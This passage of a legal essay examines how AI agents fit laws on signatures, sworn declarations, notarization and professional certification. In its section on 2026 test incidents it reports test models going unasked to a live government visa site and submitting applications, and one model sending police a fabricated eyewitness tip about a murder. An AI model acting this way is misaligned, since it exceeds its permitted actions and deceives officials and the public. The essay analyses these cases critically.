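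The number of grants makes that answer harder to assess. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Biden granted 2,490 commutations on 17 January 2025, a record for one day. The next day, a senior ethics attorney at the Justice Department wrote that describing the recipients as nonviolent was untrue or at least misleading, and that the department had not had a reasonable chance to vet them. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reported on internal emails in which officials struggled to interpret and correct some of the grants.

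Poor vetting doesn't prove that the President failed to decide, since presidents are free to decide badly. But approving 2,490 names differs from approving a description that staff then turn into names. If the description is precise, the staff only look people up, but if it is vague, they choose who goes free. Users of AI agents will often have approved only a description.

In March 2026 a source told CBS News that federal prosecutors in Washington had closed their criminal investigation of Biden's autopen use because they lacked a legal basis for charges. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports* (2026) quoted a senior Justice Department official saying the investigation was still active. Whichever account is right, a decision on prosecuting aides would not settle whether the pardons are valid.

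### When an institution signs

A large office issues far more documents than its head can read. According to the 1824 opinion, deputies signed most court records in the clerk's name with only a general verbal authority. The question is what an automated letter needs, besides a name, to count as the institution's decision.

Two wartime opinions, both in the 2005 collection, allowed officials to have their signatures applied for them but still required the officials to check the documents themselves. In 1917 the Acting Attorney General let the Farm Loan Commissioner have his signature engraved on the certificates on bonds. The Commissioner had to direct this, adopt the signature as his own and, before the bonds were finally issued, satisfy himself that each certificate was true. In 1918 the Attorney General let others apply the signature of a Navy bureau chief to orders and vouchers, but only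 after the chief had "in some appropriate way passed judgment" on them.

An institution can sometimes hand over the judgement as well, if it does so openly. When the State Department asked in 1969 about extradition warrants, the Office of Legal Counsel saw no legal obstacle to letting the Secretary of State decide on them as well as sign them. It advised a formal delegation and a new form of warrant showing that the Secretary, not the President, had issued it.

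Suppose a benefits agency's software sends a claimant a letter, over the director's name, forgiving an $800 overpayment. If the agency's rule forgives every overpayment below $1,000 that resulted from the agency's own error, and somebody has recorded the error, nothing is left to judge, because the director decided the case when she adopted the rule. If the rule forgives overpayments that would cause "undue hardship", somebody has to weigh the claimant's circumstances. Under the reasoning of the 1917 and 1918 opinions, a letter that no official considered is not the director's decision, even if an AI agent wrote three careful pages on hardship. The test in those opinions is whether the official exercised judgement, and the agent's pages are not evidence that she did.

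This is hard on the woman, who may have spent the money and could not have known how the agency produced its letter. It would also reward the agency for carelessness, because the less its officials thought about a letter, the easier it would be to withdraw. It would be better to decide whether there was a valid decision separately from who bears the loss, and to make the agency stand by letters that people have reasonably relied on. If a legislature wants software to decide hardship cases, it can pass a law allowing it, and the letters can then name the system instead of the director.

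### When one agent instructs another

AI agents also delegate. Kolt notes that even AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary agent, could create other agents to help with a task. A human agent generally may not appoint a subagent without authority. Kolt describes two usual exceptions, which apply when the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or when an emergency requires action and the agent cannot reach the principal. An AI agent that can message its user at any hour will rarely be able to rely on the emergency exception.

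A properly appointed subagent receives no more authority than the appointing agent had. Suppose a company lets its office manager spend up to $5,000 on events. She asks her AI agent to arrange a team dinner for at most $2,000. The agent passes the job to a booking agent and mistakenly gives it a $3,000 limit. The booking agent still has actual authority to spend only $2,000, the smallest limit in the chain, and only on a dinner. But the restaurant may be able to hold the company to a $3,000 bill, through apparent authority or because the law attributes the software's act to the company.

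In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply the same principle to online accounts. In their proposal, a user could let an agent do only what the user may already do in the account, and could withdraw the permission at any time.

The legal position depends on who operates the booking agent. If the office manager runs both programs, in law this is probably one person using two tools, with no subagent. If a travel company runs the booking agent, that company is a legal person and may be a subagent or simply a supplier. It then matters whether the manager agreed to its involvement. Kolt also raises the case of an AI agent that hires a human worker. A human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Software cannot carry that responsibility, so the user has to hold the worker or the software's developer responsible.

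An AI agent cannot delegate an act that the person it works for must perform personally. If a director must personally approve a certificate, her agent cannot approve it for her or have another agent do so. It may, however, ask a second agent to apply her signature to a certificate she has already approved. The second agent could receive the same instruction, "sign this for the director", in either case. It should therefore ask for evidence that she approved this particular certificate, and not accept the first agent's word. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would let one agent check whom another acts for and with what permission.

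Withdrawing authority is difficult for a similar reason. Under the Restatement, a principal's revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If the office manager cancels the dinner, she will tell her own agent, but the booking agent may still pay the deposit unless somebody tells it too.

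## Declarations that the facts are true

Most people who vouch for facts to a government do so by signing a form under penalty of perjury, without taking an oath. No official watches them sign, so an AI agent that has filled in the form is often able to enter the signature too.

### Sworn and unsworn statements

An affidavit is a written statement that the signer swears is true before a notary or another officer who can administer oaths. Since 1976, a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1746, has let people replace most affidavits with an unsworn declaration, which they must put in writing, date and sign "as true under penalty of perjury". Someone who signs abroad must add that the penalty is under the laws of the United States. The statute does not cover depositions, oaths of office or oaths that the law requires before a particular official other than a notary.

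An unsworn declaration has the same legal force as an affidavit. The signer doesn't have to visit a notary, but that also means no one else sees who signed.

The wording of a declaration determines what the signer vouches for. If a warehouse manager writes "the shipment arrived on 3 March", she is stating as fact that it arrived that day. If she adds "to the best of my knowledge and belief", she is claiming only that she believes it. Belief is not always enough. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a declaration that supports a request to decide a case without a trial must rest on personal knowledge, so a manager who only heard the date from a colleague would normally be the wrong person to sign.

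Perjury depends on what the signer believed. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1621, a person commits perjury by willfully signing as true a material statement that he or she "does not believe to be true", and the maximum prison sentence is five years. A statement is material if it could influence the decision. In *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished willful intent to give false testimony from confusion, mistake and faulty memory. A manager therefore commits perjury by changing the date to avoid a late fee, but not by misreading an 8 as a 3.

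The case of a signer who never read the statement is less clear. She has no view on whether it is true, so she does not believe it, which fits the literal words of the federal statute. But a prosecutor would also have to show that she acted willfully, and she will answer that she trusted whoever filled in the form. California's perjury law addresses this problem in section 125 of the Penal Code, which treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the person knows to be false. Signers who let agents complete their forms will often not have read them, and many will have a defence under the federal statute.

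### Who must click on a visa application

People who want to visit the United States temporarily, such as tourists or students, usually apply on an online form called the DS-160. Under the State Department's rules, a third party may help prepare the form, but applicants must click the "Sign Application" button themselves. By clicking, they certify that they have read and understood the questions and that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge and belief. The click is an unsworn declaration under § 1746, so a deliberate lie can be perjury.

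The exceptions are narrow. If an applicant is under 16 or physically unable to complete the form, a parent or guardian may complete and sign it. If there is no parent or guardian, anyone with legal custody of the applicant or a legitimate interest in the applicant may do so. Being busy or having a capable assistant does not qualify an applicant for an exception.

The questions show why the rule separates preparing the form from signing it. An agent can copy a passport number from a scan more accurately than most people can type it. It could reconstruct the applicant's recent travel from old bookings, though it would miss a trip that a friend paid for. But the form also includes a question about whether the applicant plans to engage in espionage or other illegal activity in the United States, and an agent can't find the answer in the applicant's documents.

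An applicant follows the rule if they let an agent fill in the whole form, then read it and click the button. The form asks whether anyone helped and, if so, for their name and address. The question is written for human helpers, so it's not obvious what an applicant who used an agent should answer.

The rule is harder to apply if the applicant reads the finished form and then tells the agent to click. The agent is then only an autopen, which would serve the rule's purpose, but the rule's plain words still require the applicant to click. If the applicant hasn't read the answers, the agent's click satisfies neither the rule's words nor its purpose.

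### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was testing how its models handled web tasks when they reached a real visa site, though no applicant had asked them to. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tests produced one nonimmigrant visa application on the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reported that a model was assigned to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the live site. The State Department confirmed that it had processed none of the 20 applications.

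The coverage does not establish whether a model ever completed the certification. A State Department spokesman said a testing model had submitted applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The New York Times wrote that agents had "filled out" applications, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). Cross describes all 20 as incomplete but doesn't say what was missing, and neither Cross nor EconoTimes mentions the signature button. The word "submitted" is not good evidence of a signature, because the same reports that use it also call the applications incomplete.

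Cross also doesn't say whose details the model entered. If the applicant was invented, clicking "Sign Application" could not have made a valid declaration, because the declaration would have expressed nobody's knowledge and belief.

The other false statement was a tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent on the night of 18 July through the Philadelphia police department's website on unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces the text. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. All of this was fabricated. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police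 on 7 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Except for the ban on destructive submissions, these rules covered recognisable website operations, and a tip form requires none of those. The list had no rule about statements, such as a ban on telling outsiders things the model had no grounds to believe. A ban on submitting forms would have stopped this tip, but it would also stop agents from doing much of the work people want them for.

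Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. The tip closely fits that description, though it was not a declaration under penalty of perjury. But the offence, like perjury, depends on what a person knew, and no person at Anthropic knew about the tip until more than two months later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a group of incidents in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged the real-world impact of the incidents in the report to be minimal and did not name the organisations involved. It has since switched off live internet access for agents in its internal tests, according to Cross. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first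 revealed that the White House had responded by requiring AI companies to report such behaviour. A reporting duty helps an agency only after it has received a false statement. In this case, the State Department and the police were lucky that nobody had acted on what they received.

### Can software attest at all?

One response to the tip is that Claude made no statement to the police, because software cannot make statements. On this view, attesting to something means expressing a belief that it is true and accepting responsibility if it is false. An AI agent has no beliefs and cannot take responsibility, so when it fills in a declaration, it produces the words of an attestation without attesting, as a parrot might.

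In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) say the standard view among philosophers who study knowledge is that only humans can testify. They propose a middle category, "quasi-testimony", for machine output that resembles human testimony and that people hold to similar standards. An airport announcement in a recorded or synthesised voice is one example. They list several differences from human testimony, including that machines' statements are scripted in advance and restricted to particular contexts. This describes airport announcements well, but it doesn't fit an agent that can complete a form its developers have never seen. Another difference they list, that a machine lacks the moral worth of a human who testifies, doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

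People can assert things they don't believe. Liars do, and perjury would be impossible if a declaration required belief. Honest people can do it too. Lackey (2008), in *Learning from Words*, imagines a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she thinks her duty requires it. Her pupils learn from her that humans evolved, although she doesn't believe it. If assertion does not require belief in the thing asserted, the sceptic is left with the weaker claim that a speaker must be capable of having beliefs.

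Whether AI models have beliefs is disputed. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2024) argues that a bare language model, which only predicts text, does not have beliefs in the full sense because it cannot test its words against the world. Shanahan allows that the case changes as a model gains access to outside information and ways of acting. An agent that opens a web page, finds that a form has changed and revises its plan differs from the bare model in both ways. Making the validity of a tax return depend on whether such an agent has beliefs would be unwise while the question remains unsettled.

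The sceptic has a better argument from answerability, though the term covers two different things. Brandom's *Asserting* (1983) holds that a person who asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it if challenged. An agent can do a version of this. If a landlord asks why a rental application gives the tenant's income as $52,000, the agent can produce the payslips, and if the figure is wrong, it can send a correction.

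Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say in *AI Assertion* that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They accept that models trained to be correct may meet the first condition, but argue that these models fail the second. A landlord who let a flat because of a false form cannot sanction the model by retraining it. The developer might retrain next year's model, but that would do little for the landlord.

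Requiring that a speaker be punishable for false statements may be too strict for casual statements. If an agent writes that the library closes at six, most people would say that it told them so, and it hardly matters whether they could punish it. A declaration under penalty of perjury is different because the signer accepts the risk of prosecution, which is partly why the government accepts the form without checking every line. A company has no conscience either, but it can attest in its own name because it can be sued and fined. An AI agent that signs in its own name risks nothing, so its signature does not serve the purpose of the declaration, whatever the truth about its beliefs.

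### When the principal speaks through the agent

People who think software can't attest may still accept forms it completes, because they regard the principal as the speaker. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, calls this proxy speech. A program may compose an original message, but law or convention makes someone else responsible for it. Butlin and Viebahn likewise allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. This fits ordinary practice, in which a minister who reads and approves a press release has made the statements in it, even if an adviser wrote every word.

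It fits less well if the principal never saw the statement. Suppose a tenant tells her agent to apply for every two-bedroom flat under $2,000 a month. One application has a question about whether she has ever been evicted and ends with a declaration that all the answers are true to the best of her knowledge. The agent finds no eviction papers in her email, ticks "no" and signs for her.

A defender of the proxy view can point to spokespeople. Lackey argues in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that a spokesperson with authority over a subject can make an organisation assert something its members have not considered. By the same reasoning, the tenant gave her agent authority over rental applications and so asserted whatever it wrote in them. She has little reason to complain if the landlord holds her to the answer, since she chose to use the agent and would have taken the flat.

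But holding her to the answer doesn't give the landlord what the form asked for. A promise doesn't depend on the signer's state of mind when it is signed, which is why the baker could be bound by an order she never saw. A declaration "to the best of my knowledge" describes what the tenant knows, and nobody asked her. Suppose she was evicted twelve years ago, before she had this email account. She knows about the eviction, so if she had answered the question herself, she would have either disclosed it or knowingly lied. Instead, the form misstates what she knows, even though she hasn't lied. If she was never evicted, the landlord has a true answer by luck. Bank employees created the same defect without AI when they signed foreclosure affidavits they had not read, a practice known as robo-signing.

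The tenant can avoid much of this by answering the question once, in advance. If she writes on 3 May that she has never been evicted, and lets her agent pass this on, the statement in the ninth application is hers. The agent should give the date of her statement and ask her again about anything that may have changed, such as her job. It should check that the new form asks the same question, because "Have you ever been evicted?" and "Has a landlord ever started eviction proceedings against you?" can have different true answers.

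### Facts that the agent observed itself

Some statements don't depend on what the principal knows or believes. If the tenant's agent uploads her payslips while she is asleep and reports "I sent this file at 10:02", she can't confirm it firsthand. If she declared that the file was sent, she would only be repeating what the software reported.

US courts already accept records of such events as machine output rather than as a person's statements. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with illegally re-entering the country argued that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution showed a satellite image on which Google Earth had placed a marker at the officers' recorded coordinates. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the marker was not hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements by people and the program had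 placed the marker automatically. The court recognised that machines can malfunction, but treated that as a matter for the rules on authentication, which can require the side relying on a machine's output to show that the process produces accurate results.

This suggests a way for agents to report what they have done without attesting in the full sense. The landlord needs a reason to think the process that produced "10:02" is reliable, but he doesn't have to trust the agent's character or threaten it with prison. He can compare the time with the record on his own server.

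An agent's sentence is still weaker evidence than Google Earth's marker. Google Earth calculates a position from coordinates by a fixed method, whereas a language model composes its report and can write that it sent a file when it did not. A log that the upload software writes automatically is better evidence than the agent's summary. The wording should claim no more than the log shows. For example, a server's acknowledgement at 10:02 shows that the file arrived, but does not show whether the landlord opened it.

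Many entries on a form depend partly on what the agent observed and partly on what only the principal knows. An agent that has read a tenant's payslips adding up to $52,000 can properly report that total and attach the payslips, but it cannot properly add that she has no other income, since cash from weekend work would not appear on them. It can also report that it searched her email for eviction papers and found none, and a landlord would learn something from that. But it should not state that she has never been evicted, because it searched only her email.

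The Philadelphia tip went wrong in this way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had read a web page about an unsolved murder and could truthfully have said so. "I recall seeing someone" reads as an eyewitness report, but the model had not been at the scene.

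## Why a notary has to be a person

In a certificate, a notary reports as an eyewitness who appeared before them and signed or swore to a document. Banks and land registries use these certificates, and a false one can lead to someone losing a house. In the United States, a notary public holds a commission, a state's authorisation to perform notarial acts. Many notaries now work over video, on platforms whose software carries out several of the checks. If software can examine a passport and seal a deed, what does a human notary add?

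### What the notary does

The *Model Notary Act* (2022) sets out the steps in detail. It is a draft statute from the National Notary Association, a non-profit that trains and represents notaries, and many states have adopted parts of it. Suppose a widow selling her house takes the deed to a notary for an acknowledgment, in which a signer declares that she signed a document. She may already have signed the deed at home.

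The signer first has to appear before the notary. If she appears in person, she must be close enough for them to see, hear and talk to each other and for her to hand over her identification. The notary checks an unexpired credential, such as a driver's licence or passport. If she has none, a disinterested witness who knows her can swear to her identity.

The notary then judges whether she seems competent, meaning able to understand the nature and consequences of the notarial act, and willing, meaning that nobody appears to be coercing or unduly influencing her. The drafters expect a commonsense judgement, based mainly on talking to the signer and watching her, and the notary doesn't have to investigate the sale. In their example, a signer hands over a power of attorney and calls it a contract to buy a burial plot, which gives the notary a reason to doubt that he is competent.

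If satisfied, the notary completes and signs a certificate of what happened and applies an official seal with details of the commission. The notary also records the act in a journal. Under the model act, the journal must also include requests that the notary refused. Some states have only recently required journals. According to the State of Utah's *Notary Journals Required Beginning May 6, 2026* (2026), the requirement applies to anyone who receives or renews a commission from that date.

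### What software does on a remote platform

In 2011, Virginia became the first state to let its notaries work by video. By 2023, 45 states and Washington, D.C., had authorised remote online notarization by law or emergency measure, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1977 (Irwin)* (2026). The National Notary Association's *Paper, Pixels, and Policy* (2026) gives a later but unofficial count of 48 states by 2025. California passed its law in 2023, but its notaries can't start working online until the state finishes a technology project, which is due by 2030.

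Software performs most of the identity checks on a remote signer. *Digitally Disguised*, a 2024 National Notary Association paper, describes the two usual methods. In credential analysis, the signer photographs the front and back of an identity document, and an outside service checks whether it is authentic. The signer also answers questions drawn from public and private records, such as which of five figures was last month's mortgage balance. Most states require four correct answers out of five within two minutes. Many platforms add a liveness test, which checks that the camera is showing a live person.

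In law, identity-proofing services only supply evidence. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2158* (2026) describes them as giving the notary "a means to verify" who the signer is. In practice, though, a notary who has never met the signer has little basis for overruling a service that confirms the signer's identity.

The platform can also record the session and protect the file so that any later change is evident. The U.S. Senate's *Securing and Enabling Commerce Using Remote and Electronic Notarization Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to authorise remote notarization nationwide, would require both safeguards and would let the notary make the recording "directly or through an agent". The notary keeps more control over the seal than over the recording. California's law requires notaries to keep their electronic signatures and seals under their direct and exclusive control,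 and generally bars platforms from accessing the seals.

The notary still judges whether the signer is competent and willing, and whether the video is clear enough to judge this. Under the National Notary Association's model act, a notary who shares no language with the signer may not use an interpreter and should send the signer to a bilingual colleague, because the notary has to witness first-hand the facts in the certificate. A 2025 revision made an exception for people with disabilities. By the same reasoning, a notary shouldn't rely on an AI model's assessment to certify that a signer was willing.

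### How the law defines a notary

The model act defines a notary as "an individual commissioned to perform notarial acts". It separately defines "person" to include corporations and other legal entities, so the word "individual" means that neither a company nor its software can be a notary. Applicants must be at least 18, read and write English, pass an examination and undergo a background check.

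Like the Senate bill, the Texas Secretary of State's *Title 1. Administration* defines a notary as an individual. The bill has moved slowly, and the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026) still listed it in July 2026, more than a year after its introduction.

These definitions exclude an AI notary without mentioning AI, and state officials have begun to discuss whether that is enough. The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2026) warned in slides for its January 2026 conference that existing laws "may not adequately address AI's role in notarization". It called for clear regulations and human oversight alongside AI, but the slides are not rules and don't specify which steps a person must perform. The association also holds, in a resolution it renewed in August 2025 (NASS, 2005), that only state commissioning authorities should set standards for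 new forms of notarization. On that view, a company would need a state's approval before offering a machine notary.

### The case for a machine notary

Human notaries make many elementary mistakes. The National Notary Association's *NNA and Notary officials discuss deed fraud, new laws and other issues* (2026) reports that state offices are rejecting a growing number of documents because notaries left out the date, wrote their own name where the signer's belonged or forgot to sign. The association's *Conference discusses AI, notarization errors and disability laws affecting Notaries in 2025* (2025) reports that officials complained of notaries who had failed to require the signer to appear at all. These complaints mostly concern documents bound for use abroad, which officials inspect closely, and they don't give an overall error rate. Still, a program would apply the same checks every time.

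But a program can catch a missing date without being the notary, by blocking the document's release until the human notary has filled in every field. A machine notary would also keep a complete record of each session, but remote platforms already record sessions with a human notary. Both advantages are reasons to give notaries better software.

Software would also have no personal reason to take a bribe or go along with misconduct. *Paper, Pixels, and Policy* notes that two notaries helped the September 11 hijackers obtain fake IDs, and that mortgage servicers robo-signed as many as 10,000 affidavits a month during the foreclosure crisis.

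The company that runs a machine notary might have a financial interest in the outcome, because if it earned a fee for each completed session, it would make more money by setting loose checks. The model act bars notaries from having any interest in a transaction beyond their fee, but even a fee can be a reason to finish a session that ought to stop. California's AB 1977 would reduce that pressure by letting notaries recover the platform's cost when they stop because finishing would break the law. A machine notary would need a similar rule for its operator. Fraudsters could also practise on the program, and a trick that fools a widely used one works in every session until someone fixes the flaw, while a corrupt notary taints only the documents they handle.

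The case for letting software do a notary's work is strongest for acts that involve no signer. To certify a copy, a notary compares it with the original and attests that the two are identical. The model act doesn't require the person requesting the copy to appear or prove their identity. Software can compare two electronic files exactly, and anyone who has both can repeat the comparison. A state could let software certify such copies and still rely on notaries for judgements about people.

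### The case against it

A notary who breaks the rules can lose the commission or face prosecution. The model act also recommends that each notary file a $25,000 bond, under which a surety company pays people harmed by the notary's misconduct, up to that amount. Bond amounts range from $500 in Wisconsin to $50,000 in Louisiana, which raised its bond from $10,000 in February 2026, according to the National Notary Association's *New Notary Laws*. An AI model has no commission to lose and no money to pay a claim.

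A legislature could meet part of this objection by licensing the operator and requiring it to file a bond. When California's online notarization law takes effect, the companies that run the platforms will have to register with the state and will be liable for $250 in statutory damages per violation. But a bond adequate for one notary would be far too small for a program that handles thousands of documents a day. Revoking the operator's licence would also halt all those transactions at once, so a regulator might hesitate.

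Another common objection is the risk of deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of a real person. In a video injection attack, an impostor replaces the camera's picture with a live imitation of the victim. *Digitally Disguised*, published in 2024, advises notaries to watch for odd lip movements and ask the signer to clap or wave. It reported no known attack of this kind on a real notarization. By June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had doubts about how long a video appearance could count as equivalent to meeting in person.

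This objection also applies to human notaries on video, since they see the same false picture. In one case the paper cites, deepfakes of colleagues on a video call tricked a finance worker into paying out $25 million. The surest defence, according to the paper, is to meet in person. A machine in a bank branch, with its own camera and document reader, would also make it much harder for an impostor to inject false video.

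The National Notary Association, which represents notaries, puts most weight on judgement, arguing that technology "cannot replace the human judgment and official witnessing services" they provide. It adds that earlier predictions that notaries would become obsolete proved wrong, but this is a weak argument because the earlier technology couldn't hold a conversation with a signer. A better test would be to stage sessions in which some signers are under pressure, and compare how often notaries and AI models notice. Until a model does at least as well, a state has good reason to leave the judgement with people.

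### A relative off camera

Suppose an 84-year-old man joins a video session to sign a deed giving his house to his nephew, who is sitting beside the laptop, off camera. The man's licence is genuine, so it passes credential analysis. The nephew whispers the answers to the identity questions, which a close relative may well know. The man passes the liveness test, and the platform records the session and seals the deed. The software has worked correctly, because its checks are meant to catch impostors and the man is who he says he is.

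A notary may notice that the man glances sideways before he answers. She can ask him to say in his own words what he is signing and where he will live afterwards. She can also ask him to turn the laptop around, ask anyone else to leave the room, or refuse to continue. She may still notice nothing wrong, because most platforms show only the signer's head and the nephew may have rehearsed the answers with him. In 2026 Virginia became the first state to require training for notaries on deed fraud and the financial exploitation of older people.

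An AI model could ask the same questions, and it might be better at hearing a whisper. But a second voice could also belong to a daughter helping her father with the laptop, or to an interpreter he needs because of a disability. A program that stopped whenever it heard one would turn away many of the people who most need help, but if it ignored second voices, it would fail to stop the nephew. For now, it makes sense for software to alert the notary and for her to decide whether to continue. If she is still unsure, she can insist on seeing the man in person with his nephew outside the room.

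### An AI agent as the signer

Suppose a daughter holds her father's power of attorney and wants to sell his flat. She may sign the deed as his attorney, and the notary then checks her identity, not his. She sends her AI agent to the video session in her place.

The agent fails the identity check. The model act accepts only credentials that governments issue to human beings, and the Senate bill provides for remote appearance only by an "individual". The father couldn't solve this by naming the agent in the power of attorney, because the law doesn't let him appoint software.

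If the agent appears before the notary with the daughter's face and voice, it is a deepfake, even though she agreed to it. Her consent might be enough for an autopen, because an autopen signature depends on whether she decided to sign. But the notary's certificate would falsely state that she appeared.

Letting agents appear as themselves would not help the buyer much. The 2022 model act dropped its certificate for people who sign for someone else, because the drafters thought a notary shouldn't have to determine whether a person is signing for herself or for another. So the buyer would learn that a program had attended the session, but not whether it had authority to sell the flat.

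The agent can still draft the deed, book the notary and upload the file. For an in-person acknowledgment, the daughter only has to declare to the notary that she signed, so the agent might apply her signature beforehand on her instruction, if state law treats that as her signing. It couldn't sign beforehand for a remote session under the model act, which requires all signatures to be made in real time while she and the notary view the same document. If the document is a sworn statement, she must take the oath and sign in the notary's presence.

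### Notaries who advise the parties

In the civil-law systems of much of continental Europe and Latin America, notaries are legal professionals who draft important documents and explain them to both sides. A US notary who isn't a lawyer may not give legal advice, and the model act also bars notaries from claiming the powers of their foreign counterparts. Louisiana, whose law has civil-law roots, has been cautious about moving its most formal documents online. Its legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 35* (2026) asks for a study of remote notarization for "authentic acts", which the parties sign before a notary and two witnesses.

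Civil-law notaries could give AI more of their work than US notaries can, because they draft deeds and explain the terms, and a model can help with both. But they would also be harder to replace, since both parties rely on them for impartial advice. Before the 84-year-old gave away his house, a civil-law notary would have to explain to him that he might lose the right to live there, and the notary could learn more from his reaction than from his answer to any identity question.

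## Certificates that depend on a licence or an office

A notary reports what happened in front of her. An engineer who seals the drawings for a footbridge claims that the bridge will hold, which the people who cross it cannot check. They can rely on her because the state tested her before it let her practise, the seal means that she directed the design, and she can lose her licence if she sealed the drawings carelessly.

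Lawyers, company officers, auditors and doctors also sign to certify judgements that outsiders can't easily test. The wording of each standard determines how much of the work an AI agent can do before the signature becomes false.

### What a lawyer certifies to a court

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer must sign every pleading and motion in a US federal civil case, or the party must sign personally if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as delay, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it after further investigation. They certify this to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

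A tenant who declares something "to the best of my knowledge" describes only what she knows, whereas a lawyer who signs a court filing also vouches for having looked into the facts. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), a directory publisher had accused a competitor of copying ten entries that the publisher said it had falsified as traps. The judge's law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten contained no false information. The Supreme Court held that the publisher, which had signed some of the papers itself, owed the court a reasonable inquiry and could not rely on its good faith alone.

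In 1989 the same court had described the signer's duty under Rule 11 as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A lawyer may leave the research to an assistant, but she is as responsible for the result as if she had done it herself.

AI-invented citations have tested this rule more than anything else in recent years. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, which made up court decisions. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief, but did not read the cases it cited. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must still ensure that their filings are accurate.

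In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. The court fined the lawyer who had drafted it with his firm's own AI tool $3,000 and removed him from the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for letting their signatures be added to the motion without reading it. Later that year, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring anyone. She disqualified three lawyers from the case in front of her and referred the matter to the state bar. By the end of 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed several hundred decisions worldwide that dealt with invented material, many of them involving people without lawyers, though it can't include inventions that nobody noticed.

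An agent with access to a legal database can check in seconds whether a case exists, so citations to nonexistent cases should become rare. The lawyer also certifies that the case supports the argument, which is harder to check.

The US Patent and Trademark Office applies similar duties to the papers it receives. Its guidance of April 2024 allows applicants and their lawyers to use AI tools to prepare filings, but a person must sign each filing and insert the signature personally. Assuming that an AI tool is accurate does not meet the office's standard of reasonable inquiry. A patent lawyer therefore cannot read and approve a filing and then have her agent type her name at the bottom, although the President may sign a bill in roughly that way.

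### The engineer's seal

In the United States, an engineer may seal only work done under her "responsible charge". The model law that many states draw on defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers, the profession's main US association, holds that an engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has finished them has not been in responsible charge.

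If an AI agent designs a footbridge and an engineer then reviews the drawings and finds no mistakes, she still may not seal them under the association's interpretation, because she made none of the design decisions. She probably could if she had chosen the type of structure, set the loads and materials, and used the agent to calculate the beam sizes. Engineers have used software for such calculations for decades.

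This can seem backwards, because an engineer who recalculates an agent's design may understand it better than one who glanced at a junior colleague's work each week. Florida's rules for engineers who take over another engineer's project offer a solution. The successor may seal the work after recreating it and must be able to produce the calculations on request. The same rule would suit an agent's design, though recreating the work would take much of the time the agent had saved.

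The 1981 collapse of two walkways in a Kansas City hotel shows why the profession insists that engineers control the work they seal. The original design hung both walkways from continuous rods. The steel fabricator replaced each rod with two shorter ones, which doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway, and 114 people died. The engineer who had sealed the structural drawings argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The Missouri authorities rejected this argument and revoked his licence and the project engineer's. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. An engineer who says that an AI agent handled the connections will have no better defence.

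### Company officers and auditors

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. Each of them certifies that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact;
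- as far as they know, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition in all material respects;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them within the previous 90 days;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud involving managers or others with a significant role in them.

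Securities and Exchange Commission rules forbid anyone to sign this certificate for an officer under a power of attorney. A related criminal provision allows up to ten years in prison for an officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the provision's requirements, and up to twenty if the officer does so willfully.

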